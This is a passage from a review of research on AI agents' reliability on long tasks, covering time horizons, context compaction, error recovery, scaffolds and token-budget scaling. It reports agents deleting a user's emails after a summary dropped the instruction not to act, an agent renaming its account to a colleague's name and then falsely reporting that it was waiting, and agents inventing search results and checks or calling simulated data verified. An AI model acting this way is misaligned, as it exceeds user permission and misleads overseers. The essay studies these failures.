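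With *k* = 1 the risk is constant, and with *k* below 1 it falls. Every agent had a *k* below 1, mostly around 0.6, and the people who attempted METR's tasks had about 0.37. The next table shows what these values imply for a 50% horizon of eight hours.

| | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | Agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 1-hour task | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| Success on a 32-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |
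| 80% horizon | 2.6 h | 73 min | 22 min |
| 99% horizon | 7 min | 25 s | 0.3 s |

So if a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would do better on very long tasks and worse on short ones. Ord takes this as a sign that an important gap remains between people and agents. But the human figures pool people of different ability, which weakens the evidence because pooling produces a low *k* by itself, just as mixing easy and hard tasks does for agents. METR's data can't yet show whether the risk of failure falls during each task, or stays constant within each task but differs between tasks.

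The bottom row of the table shows the risk of extrapolating, because it implies that skilled people become unreliable at tasks longer than a third of a second, which nobody believes. Ord notes that this formula and METR's S-shaped curve fit the data about equally well, with METR's slightly ahead, yet one gives a 99% horizon 20 times shorter than the other. For an agent with a horizon of a 40-hour week, as Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra, the constant rate would put the 99% horizon at 35 minutes, and *k* = 0.6 would put it at about two minutes. If "reliably" means 99 times in 100, the old figure of a few minutes could still be right for the best agents of late 2026, or it could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

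The new formula doesn't fully fit the data either. With *k* at 0.6, the ratio between the two horizons should be 6.6 for every agent, but for Claude Opus 4.5 it was 10.7. Ord had expected that model to show a more human-like *k* and was "pretty puzzled" when it didn't. He suspects noise is the cause.

An agent's failure rate also varies with the kind of work. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) estimated that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because of the models' poor vision. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. The note also mentions SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, where a job's price was unrelated to the models' success rate. Price should roughly track hours of work, and the note doesn't explain why success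 didn't vary with it. So a half-life, like a fitted horizon, holds only for a particular collection of tasks.

### Long sums with the plan supplied

All these curves compare different tasks, so they can't show what happens within a run. The Tower of Hanoi result in Communications of the ACM suggests that *p* doesn't stay constant within a run. Claude solved the 127-move puzzle less than 80% of the time. With the same risk on every move, it should have solved the 255-move puzzle up to 64% of the time, but it almost never did. Either the risk per move rose with the length of the puzzle, or something other than a slip on a single move stopped it.

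Sinha and colleagues built a task to test *execution*, meaning carrying out a plan, separately from making the plan or knowing the facts, so they supplied the plan and the facts. The model gets a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, it gets one of the words, looks up its number, adds that to a running total and reports the new total.

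The researchers ran seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and told them to answer without any written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Under the *p*^*n* formula, that implies an average accuracy of about 95% per turn or less, well below its accuracy on the first turn. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, even though the smaller ones could already do a single turn.

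Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had added correctly to its own previous total, right or wrong, so one early mistake didn't make every later turn count as wrong. Accuracy per turn still fell as the run went on. When they tested the operations separately, the models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers throughout the test. Keeping a running total was harder, and doing so while also looking up the numbers was harder still.

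Accuracy could have declined because the record of past turns grew longer, or because mistakes in that record led to more mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers rewrote the record to include a chosen share of wrong totals and measured accuracy on turn 100. With a flawless record, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed nearly perfect. But when the record contained errors, accuracy fell for all of these models, including the largest, and it fell further as the share of errors rose.

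The researchers call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest it happens because training rewards a model for producing the most likely continuation of a text, and a page of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. They say people usually get better at a task as they repeat it, but they didn't test any people.

Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each total were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong record of earlier answers as with a correct one. This may be because their training rewarded right answers more than likely text, or because the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns. The researchers also found that, in their reasoning, the models worked on each turn without referring back to their old answers. Ordinary models asked to think step by step were still less accurate when the record contained errors.

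Reasoning also let models add many more numbers in a single turn. Without it, no model could add more than six at 80% accuracy, not even the 670-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, passed 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If every addition carried the same risk of error, these scores would mean one error in about 540 additions for Gemini, one in 1,900 for Claude and one in 9,800 for GPT-5. All three would then score 99.8% or better on a test of single additions.

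Other remedies were less successful. Telling a model to recheck its past totals on every turn used up the available space sooner, and the model made arithmetic errors while rechecking. Taking a majority vote among several answers, with the same number of tokens as step-by-step reasoning, helped only slightly. Showing the model only the last few turns helped a lot, but this works because the model can update a running total without seeing older turns, which is rarely true of real projects.

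The experiment is deliberately artificial, and any real agent would do the sum with a calculator. Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in published records of failed agent runs. They estimated that something like self-conditioning was present in about 20% of the failures on a benchmark of research questions, 33% on an online shopping benchmark and 48% on a benchmark of simulated household chores. These figures are rough because deciding which failures count takes judgment. Even so, the results show that a model can fail a long task despite being able to do every part of it, contrary to sceptics' usual reading of such failures. Larger models and more test-time compute both reduced this kind of failure.

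### Full contexts and lossy summaries

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and this text is its *context*. A long job produces more text than fits. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes three things that are often given the same name: how many steps a task needs, how much text a model can read at once, and whether information survives from one stage of the work to the next. A bigger context doesn't guarantee that information survives, and an agent with a small context can complete a very long task if its scaffold saves good notes.

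The usual way of making room is *compaction*. When the context is nearly full, a model summarizes the work so far, the scaffold deletes the original, and the agent continues from the summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what gets lost by asking an agent to go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, it received a message to continue that gave no permission to delete, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so a missing instruction wasn't the only cause.

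The researchers then planted 15 different instructions of this kind in conversations of about 100,000 tokens. The summaries kept 17% of them on average. The share varied with the material, from 7% to 98% for GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest summariser they tried. No method kept more than 29% of 126 instructions that arose in real programming jobs.

Summaries of longer conversations lost a larger share of the instructions. For one type of material, summaries of 10,000-token conversations kept about 90% of the instructions, and that share fell steadily as the conversations grew to 100,000 tokens. The summaries stayed about the same size, so each one had to condense up to ten times as much text.

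Compaction doesn't fit the *p*^*n* formula well. After a bad summary, the agent may carry out every later step correctly and still produce something the user has forbidden. The risk is also zero until the context fills up and then jumps with every summary, so a task just long enough to need one may be much riskier than a slightly shorter task. But this is one of the easier failures to repair. Wang and colleagues added a separate program that collects the user's standing instructions and attaches them to each summary. The program kept over 90% of the instructions without any change to the model.

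### Errors that stay in the run

The basic formula overstates failure because it treats every mistake as fatal, whereas programmers fix most of theirs. If an agent errs on a fraction *e* of its steps and repairs a fraction *c* of its errors in time, its rate of fatal errors is *e* × (1 − *c*). An agent with a 1% error rate that repairs nine errors out of ten can go 693 steps, instead of 69, before its chance of success falls to 50%. It would gain as much by making a tenth as many errors. METR credited part of the growth in horizons up to 2025 to "greater reliability and self-awareness in task execution", along with better reasoning and use of tools.

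One run illustrates how repairs fail. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner, over the office chat, where to find some code. It opened the administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". Then it sent the question to a different colleague and, for the remaining 81 turns, reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this run as an example and traces where the error entered in 95 other failed runs, from six systems in which several agents work together. The first error that led to the failure came at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 42% of the runs, it was a bad decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a search result or a check it had never carried out.

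In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's context but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but continued anyway. In a search for gyms, one agent whose job was to check results noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. A typical new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem came back in another form.

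Ordinary computer programs often recover from a failure by returning to a saved earlier state. The researchers estimate that doing the same with the agent would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, and the agent would have repeated it after going back.

The labels behind these numbers came from a language model, Claude, and no human has checked a sample of them, though Claude's choice of the first error was within one step of the human label in 59% of the runs that already had one. The study also can't show how often agents recover from errors, because it includes only failed runs, and an agent that noticed and fixed its error would usually have succeeded. Some of the failures weren't caused by the agents. In 26 of 58 runs from one system, the model provider's content filter shut down the coordinating agent,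 and in 25 of these the scaffold then submitted a final answer that no agent had written.

The early errors fit Ord's revised view that risk falls during a task. If the risk were constant, an agent that fails half its tasks would make its fatal error at a median of about 40% of the way through its failed runs, but here the median was 18%. Part of the difference may come from agents that go wrong and then loop until their time runs out, which lengthens the run and makes the error seem earlier.

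### What a better scaffold changes

If agents fail because they lose track of the task and trust their own false reports, a scaffold that tracks progress and checks those reports should help without any change to the model. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three roles, normally all played by the same model. A *manager* keeps a list of what is done and what remains, and assigns one piece of work at a time. An *executor* does that piece with a fresh context, and the scaffold then discards its working record. An *auditor* inspects the files or the screen but is not allowed to change anything. The manager marks a piece as done only if the auditor's evidence supports it, whatever the executor reported.

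OSWorld 2.0 is a set of 108 desktop tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. The model Qwen 3.7-Plus completed three of them (2.8%) with the benchmark's standard setup and nine (8.3%) with the new scaffold. With the new scaffold, it used 3.6 times as many output tokens per task, 104,000 instead of 28,900. Counting the tokens used on failed tasks, each success took about 1.25 million output tokens, about 20% more than the 1.04 million with the standard setup.

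The comparison isn't clean, because the standard setup allowed only one screen action at a time, while the new scaffold could also use the command line. Such differences matter, since in the official results Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of the tasks with single actions and 18.2% when it could send several at once. Two other benchmarks gave fairer tests, because Ma and colleagues ran the same model on them with and without the extra roles.

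| Benchmark | Success before | Success after | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (desktop work) | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times as many (output only) |
| WeaveBench (screen and command line) | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |

The extra checking can be worthwhile when it stops an agent from continuing with an approach that has failed. In one WeaveBench task, the agent without the new scaffold recognised that a dialogue box had stopped responding but kept returning to it for more than 400 steps. With the scaffold, the failed attempt went on the list, later executors collected the missing evidence another way, and the score rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

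The scaffold's effect on token use also depended on the model. On 17 WeaveBench tasks involving games, it tripled Qwen's token use but cut Claude Opus 4.7's by a third, probably because Claude needed fewer rounds of correction. Both models scored higher with it. Qwen with the scaffold averaged 0.733 and Claude without it 0.680, so on this small set a better scaffold helped more than a stronger model, though Qwen used about twice as many tokens. Ma and colleagues changed several things together (the list, the fresh contexts and the independent check), and their comparisons don't show how much each contributed. Chen and colleagues consider how to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's one of the field's main unsolved measurement problems, along with whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

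The gains were smaller, and sometimes negative, on short analytical tasks where the difficulty lay in mathematics, coding or seeing the screen correctly. An auditor can catch a wrong answer and send it back, but the executor still has to be able to produce a right one. Every other way of reducing slips has the same limit. Such methods should help on tasks near an agent's horizon, which it finishes only some of the time. On tasks it fails every time, the obstacle may be a single step that it can't do at all, and *p* is zero for that step however carefully the agent handles the rest.

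## What more tokens buy on a single task

A bigger budget can help an agent that ran out of tokens or made an avoidable mistake, and there are two ways to spend it. *Serial* spending lets one attempt run longer, so the agent can test its work and fix mistakes. *Parallel* spending, or repeated sampling, runs several separate attempts at the same task and keeps one of the results.

### Separate attempts and the need for a checker

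If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
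| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one right answer. The user still has to identify it, and picking an answer at random brings the chance of success back to 1%. A test suite or a proof assistant can find the right answer easily. A majority vote finds it only if the wrong answers vary so much that none of them is as common as the right one.

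Brown and colleagues (2024, quoted in METR, July 2026) studied repeated sampling and found that the share of problems with at least one right answer kept rising as the number of attempts grew by four orders of magnitude. But without an automatic checker, voting and models trained to score answers stopped helping after several hundred attempts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that trained scorers are only proxies for correctness, and that their validity depends on how developers trained them.

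Agents are not good at choosing among their own answers either. *Benchmark Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on search, coding, reasoning and tool use. When the agents made more attempts, they produced a right answer more often, but they hardly got more accurate at picking one.

The formula also assumes that *p* is the same for every task, but GPT-5, as noted earlier, always passed about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed another third. If it succeeds half the time on the rest, one attempt at each task solves half of all the tasks, and ten attempts solve two thirds. With *p* set to the average of 50%, the formula would give 99.9% for ten attempts.

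When *p* varies widely across tasks, returns can look logarithmic. Suppose four tasks have success rates of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. Ten attempts at each solve 0.8 tasks on average, 100 solve 1.7 and 1,000 solve 2.7. Each tenfold increase adds about one solved task, even though the gains on any single task soon level off. METR's review gives the real example of AlphaCode, a programming system whose success rate rose from almost 0% with one attempt to over 15% with 1,000 and over 30% with a million.

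Repeated sampling is a poor way to reach much longer tasks. Under Ord's constant failure rate, an agent with a one-hour horizon finishes a four-hour task once in 16 tries on average. It needs 11 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, compared with 22 for a five-hour task and 710 for a ten-hour task. Each doubling of the number of attempts lengthens the task it can finish at even odds by only about an hour.

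An agent that can check its work every hour, and redo only the last hour if something is wrong, does far better. It needs two tries per hour of work on average, so a ten-hour task takes about 20 hours of work. Serial spending therefore helps more on long tasks, provided the agent notices its mistakes. But *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?* (2026) reviews research showing that models rarely correct themselves without an outside signal, and that letting them repair their own work brings modest gains for the same spending.

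### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested serial spending in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 on five benchmarks. They also used AISI's earlier results from two cybersecurity tests, one of ten models and one of five.

On the five main benchmarks, each model made ten attempts at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In five attempts, the scaffold reported whether each answer was right and ended the attempt at the first fully correct one. In the other five, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. The scaffold summarised older work when the context passed 130,000 tokens and ended an attempt if the agent kept submitting equivalent answers.

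The table shows the average gain from exceeding the budgets that other evaluators usually allow. The last column gives that gain per tenfold increase in budget, which puts the benchmarks on a common scale.

| Benchmark | Top of usual budget | Budget tested | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
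| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that models gain little on either software benchmark beyond the usual budgets, which is misleading for TerminalBench because its budget rose by only 37%. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the limit, and they gained more per tenfold increase in budget than on Humanity's Last Exam. But a slope measured over such a short stretch is uncertain, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied a lot between models.

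The researchers count a curve as flat when it rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, all six models flattened on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models flattened early, while the later ones generally kept improving up to larger budgets. On Humanity's Last Exam, five of the six flattened before the limit without feedback. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern.

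The cybersecurity tests allowed models more tokens. One consists of 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which the agent breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. The other, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens. Three of the five models were still improving at that limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had stalled, and Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had levelled off after completing most of the steps.

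AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 analysis of this work, reports a larger gain on software. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved results on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. Most of the contrast with the table comes from the different starting budget, since much of this gain occurs at budgets evaluators already use.

The 25% is probably a relative increase, which would take a score of 50% to about 62%. In the same sentence, AISI reports a 22% gain on Humanity's Last Exam, which can't mean percentage points because scores there rose by only 12 points over a much wider range of budgets. AISI found no gain on HealthBench beyond the usual budget, and suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

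Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Submissions after the first added 25 points when the agent was told which answers were wrong, and nine points when it wasn't. Users with real questions of that kind have no answer key, so the smaller figure is more relevant to them. On software repairs, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without, and good tests often exist to provide that feedback. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically clear effect on whether the agent eventually succeeded.

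Even the results without feedback overstate the agents' performance, because the researchers gave credit if *any* submission was right. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered results on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro did not drop, because models that found a correct repair kept it.

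Few attempts failed because the tokens ran out. In most failures, the agent stopped finding new approaches long before then. On Humanity's Last Exam with feedback, 46% of attempts ended because the agent kept submitting equivalent answers after learning that they were wrong, and only 4% used up the budget. TerminalBench was the main exception, where 13% of attempts ran out of tokens even with feedback.

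McFadyen and colleagues' method may exaggerate the gains. They derived the whole curve from long attempts by recording how many tokens each had used when it first succeeded. METR warns in its review that this matches separate tests at each budget only if agents don't plan around the budget. An agent that knows it has one million tokens might hurry and do better than an agent with ten million does in its first million.

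### Carrying on or starting again

The same data show whether ten short attempts beat one long attempt with the same total number of tokens. The researchers counted a task as solved if any attempt solved it, which assumes a perfect checker that can always identify a correct attempt.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | 23,000 |
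| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23 to 30 million |

On the two question-and-answer benchmarks, starting new attempts helps even at small token budgets. On the other three, the agent works in a computer environment and needs many tokens to make progress on any attempt, so at smaller budgets one long attempt does better than ten that stop too soon.

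Fresh attempts raise the success rate far less than they would if their outcomes were independent. Suppose cutting the budget to a tenth halved the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam to 21%. Ten independent attempts would then solve about 90% of the questions, but the measured figure is 61%. The models must nearly always get many of the remaining questions wrong.

The HealthBench gain may be partly due to grading errors. A language model scored the answers, and its scores differed from those of two stronger models by more than 0.2 on about a third of submissions, when a passing score was 0.38. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they go equally in both directions. They would cancel out in an average, but they can still inflate the pass rate when one high score in ten attempts is enough to pass.

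On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from starting again. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Older agents showed the opposite pattern. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a blog post by joelbkr of METR, discusses METR's early tests on machine-learning research problems. A single attempt levelled off, but the best result from many short attempts kept improving well past 12 to 20 attempts, where the researchers thought they saw the gains slowing. The agents could see their scores while working, so a simple scaffold could have run the attempts one after another and kept the best.

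In *Infrathon*, one long run usually beat the best of several short ones, and its advantage grew with the size of the job. The best of four short runs averaged 102.6% of the long run's score on small pieces of code, 96.9% on components of a larger program, and 77.3% on complete systems.

A likely reason is that agents take longer to make progress on complete systems. Across Infrathon's 150 runs, agents working on systems took a median of 41% of their time to reach 90% of their final score, compared with 25% for small pieces of code and 12% for components. A run on a system that stops at a quarter of the full time will usually miss much of the score it could have reached. On one component task, both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were behind the better of two 12-hour runs when their long runs reached 12 hours, and both overtook it within the next two hours.

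The comparison covers only six tasks, with one long run per model on each. It also matches the runs by GPU hours rather than tokens, so token use may have differed. But results from all 150 runs also suggest that later work helps, though modestly. In 135 of them, the best score improved during the second half. The median gain was about 3% among runs that already had a score at halfway, and 33 runs gained more than 10%.

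Agents sometimes improved after a long flat stretch. In 51 runs, the agent set a new best score after going at least a quarter of its time without one, and in 29 of those the new score was more than 1% higher. Stopping each run at the first plateau would have missed these gains.

### Token budgets and task length

AISI also measured how budgets affect time horizons on its capture-the-flag tasks. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% horizon of roughly two hours. With 50 million, it was about 14 hours. A 20-fold increase in tokens thus made the horizon seven times longer, which gives an elasticity of:

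ln 7 / ln 20 ≈ 0.65

Another recent model went from around 40 minutes to around four hours over the same range, an elasticity of 0.60. At an elasticity of 0.65, doubling the budget lengthens the horizon by 57%, and doubling the horizon takes 2.9 times as many tokens. Returns are diminishing but far from a plateau. Measurements at two budgets can't show whether the curve bends between them. Whether 0.65 is a poor return also depends on how much people gain from extra time.

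The returns look worse when the measure is the success rate. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published with the security company Irregular in March 2026, found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. This logarithmic curve is compatible with the power law that an elasticity describes, because over the middle of the range, success falls by roughly equal steps each time tasks double in length. So a budget increase that adds a fixed amount to the success rate also multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor.

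Neither pattern has to continue. *EdgeBench* (2026) tracks agents' best scores over hours of work and fits them with an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic time scale. The middle of the curve looks like a straight line, so a test that covers only the middle can't show where scores will level off.

In its July analysis, AISI also compared the tokens a task needs with the time it takes a person. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI plotted the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each task against human completion time. It reports a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, but doesn't specify whether the exponent applies to tokens or to time.

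The layout of the chart suggests that tokens grow as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so an hour-long task would need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. AISI's round figures are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for week-long work. These imply a much larger increase, since even going from 9,000 tokens to one million is a 111-fold increase.

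The figures fit better if human time grows as tokens to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, rather than the reverse. Tokens would then grow as human time to the power of 1.0 to 1.4, so a task twice as long would need between 2 and 2.7 times as many. This reading is more plausible, but AISI hasn't yet published the underlying work, and its round figures may be imprecise.

On that reading, task length would have an elasticity of 0.7 to 1.0 with respect to tokens, slightly above the 0.60 and 0.65 from the horizons. A gap in this direction makes sense because the power law uses only successful runs, so it shows how many tokens a longer task needs when some agent can do it. Raising one model's budget also involves tasks that the model can't do with any number of tokens, which would lower the elasticity.

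Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* draws the same distinction. Returns diminish when a model needs more and more tokens for each further improvement because the task is near the limit of its ability. A bill that grows with the size of the job isn't a sign of this, since people also charge more for longer jobs.

The power law may also understate how fast token needs grow. Tasks that needed more tokens than any agent had are missing from the chart, and these are more likely to be long tasks than short ones.

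### Why low limits hold back newer models most

Extra tokens help little once an agent has gone wrong. In AISI's March tests, models from before November 2025 gained less from larger budgets. Earlier agents often stopped improving quickly because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from failures. Newer models could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

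McFadyen and colleagues separated three ways a newer model can improve. It can solve tasks older models couldn't, solve the same tasks more consistently, or solve them with fewer tokens. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks where the researchers could measure this, were more consistent on five, and used fewer tokens on four.

The first two improvements explain why newer models benefit more from large budgets. A task that a model can't solve adds nothing to its curve at any budget. Once a newer model can solve it, the task raises that model's curve, but often only at large budgets, because hard tasks tend to need many tokens. An agent that makes fewer fatal mistakes is also more likely to still be on track when it gets the extra tokens.

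Newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens on the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but the trend was weak or absent on the other three benchmarks. AISI also notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection.

A low token limit can therefore make models look less capable than they are. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded only partial progress. A reader could easily have concluded that no model could finish a 20-hour attack.

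A limit of 2.5 million tokens per task also made progress look slower than it was, because it held back the newest models most. With that limit, AISI had estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. For models released in the year before July 2026, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. If the 4.7-month estimate applied to that year too, the higher limit would imply a doubling time of about 2.9 months.

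Evaluators sometimes have a good reason to keep the token limit low. METR's review quotes AISI as saying that without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. A low limit keeps some tasks difficult, which helps to rank models, but the resulting horizon then depends on the limit as much as on the model.

Other tests are too short because the agents stop early. On PostTrainBench, where agents have ten hours to improve a language model, joelbkr reports that several stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher. *Infrathon* used software that prompted agents to continue when they tried to finish early. In three runs the researchers examined, scores then rose by 7%, 14% and 25%.

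Even when a larger token budget raises the success rate, several shorter attempts can solve more tasks with the same number of tokens. AISI's March report gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The larger budget would also cover 25 separate attempts at two million each. If every task had a 5% chance of success on each attempt, those attempts would solve 72% of tasks, compared with 30% for the long run. If the 5% came from a few easy tasks that the model always solves, the 25 attempts would still solve only 5%. The average success rate doesn't show which case applies.

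AISI and Irregular suggest tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On difficult tasks, this cost fell at first as the budget grew, because very short attempts almost never succeed, then rose as more of the money went to runs that had effectively already failed. The budget that minimizes cost per success can be well below the budget needed to see what the model can do.

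### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Most of these curves can't go down, because an agent that finds a good solution and then spoils it keeps its credit. *EdgeBench* and *Infrathon* record the best score so far, and McFadyen and colleagues give credit for any right answer along the way. Researchers have to score the final answer to find out whether extra tokens can make it worse.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) did this with questions designed to mislead. In one, the user has an apple and an orange, and a friend says there is a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious apple and a navel orange. The model has to say how many fruits there are, and the answer is two. The researchers wrote 2,500 questions with irrelevant statistics like this one and another 2,500 with irrelevant code.

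With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 correctly answered nearly all the questions that included irrelevant statistics. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% on these questions and to about 80% on the questions with code. In their written reasoning, models noticed the distraction, considered the simple answer and then returned to the distraction. The effect depended on the model, and OpenAI's o3 became more accurate on the code questions when the researchers asked it to reason for longer.

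DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop in accuracy, from 70% to 30% on questions with five irrelevant statistics. The drop appeared when the researchers let the model choose how long to reason and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones, but not when they set the amount of reasoning themselves. A confused model may both write more and answer wrongly, so the extra length may have been a result of the confusion more than a cause of the errors. The results for Claude Opus 4 are stronger evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy, because its accuracy fell in both kinds of test.

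Longer reasoning also hurt performance on logic puzzles with many clues and on predictions of students' grades, where models began to rely on irrelevant details. Showing the models worked examples largely fixed the grade predictions. The researchers found no such harm on standard arithmetic benchmarks and had to build special questions to produce it. They tested 2025 models on short problems, so the size of the effect on late-2026 agents is unknown.

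Extra work can also make agents' results worse. Li and colleagues found that more turns helped their ten models up to a point, then results fluctuated or declined. That point varied with the model and the kind of task. They attribute this to the agents eventually being overwhelmed by the growing record of past work. McFadyen and colleagues' scaffold summarised old work before the context filled up, which may be one reason newer models could use millions of tokens with it.

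Saving every version prevents much of this damage if a checker can identify the best one. The agents that worked without feedback on HealthBench had no such checker, and many replaced a good answer with a worse one.

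## People and agents given the same time

Diminishing returns count against agents only if people do better with the same extra time. The belief that they do comes largely from one experiment, METR's RE-Bench, published in November 2024, in which machine-learning experts and agents worked on the same seven research problems for the same number of hours. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, according to *Technical Performance*, a review by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. People were slightly ahead at eight hours, and at 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents.

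### How RE-Bench filled 32 hours

Neev Parikh of METR explained the experiment in *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview from The Cognitive Revolution. In one task, the solver speeds up a program that fine-tunes a language model. In another, the solver builds a language model without using division or exponentials, which rules out the standard designs. Scores are set so that zero means no improvement on the starting program and one means matching the task's designer, who had typically spent several days on a solution.

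METR recruited its experts through professional contacts, leading PhD programmes and its own hiring process, and gave them tasks in their own fields. The experts could use the internet and language models, so RE-Bench compared agents working alone with people who could use AI help.

People spent much of the first two hours reading and getting to know the code, and produced little in that time. Agents wrote a first solution within minutes and often improved the score within 15 minutes, but later they tended to keep trying the same approach. METR therefore split the agents' longer budgets into short runs, wiped everything between runs and kept the best result. The best of sixteen half-hour runs did much better than one eight-hour run. The newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with half-hour runs and OpenAI's o1-preview with two-hour runs.

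No expert worked on a task for more than eight hours, so the human results for longer budgets also combine separate attempts. For the 32-hour figure, METR repeatedly drew four people from those who had tried a task, took their best score and averaged the results.

| Total time | People | Agent using 2-hour runs | Agent using 30-minute runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | One person, after two hours | 1 run | Best of 4 |
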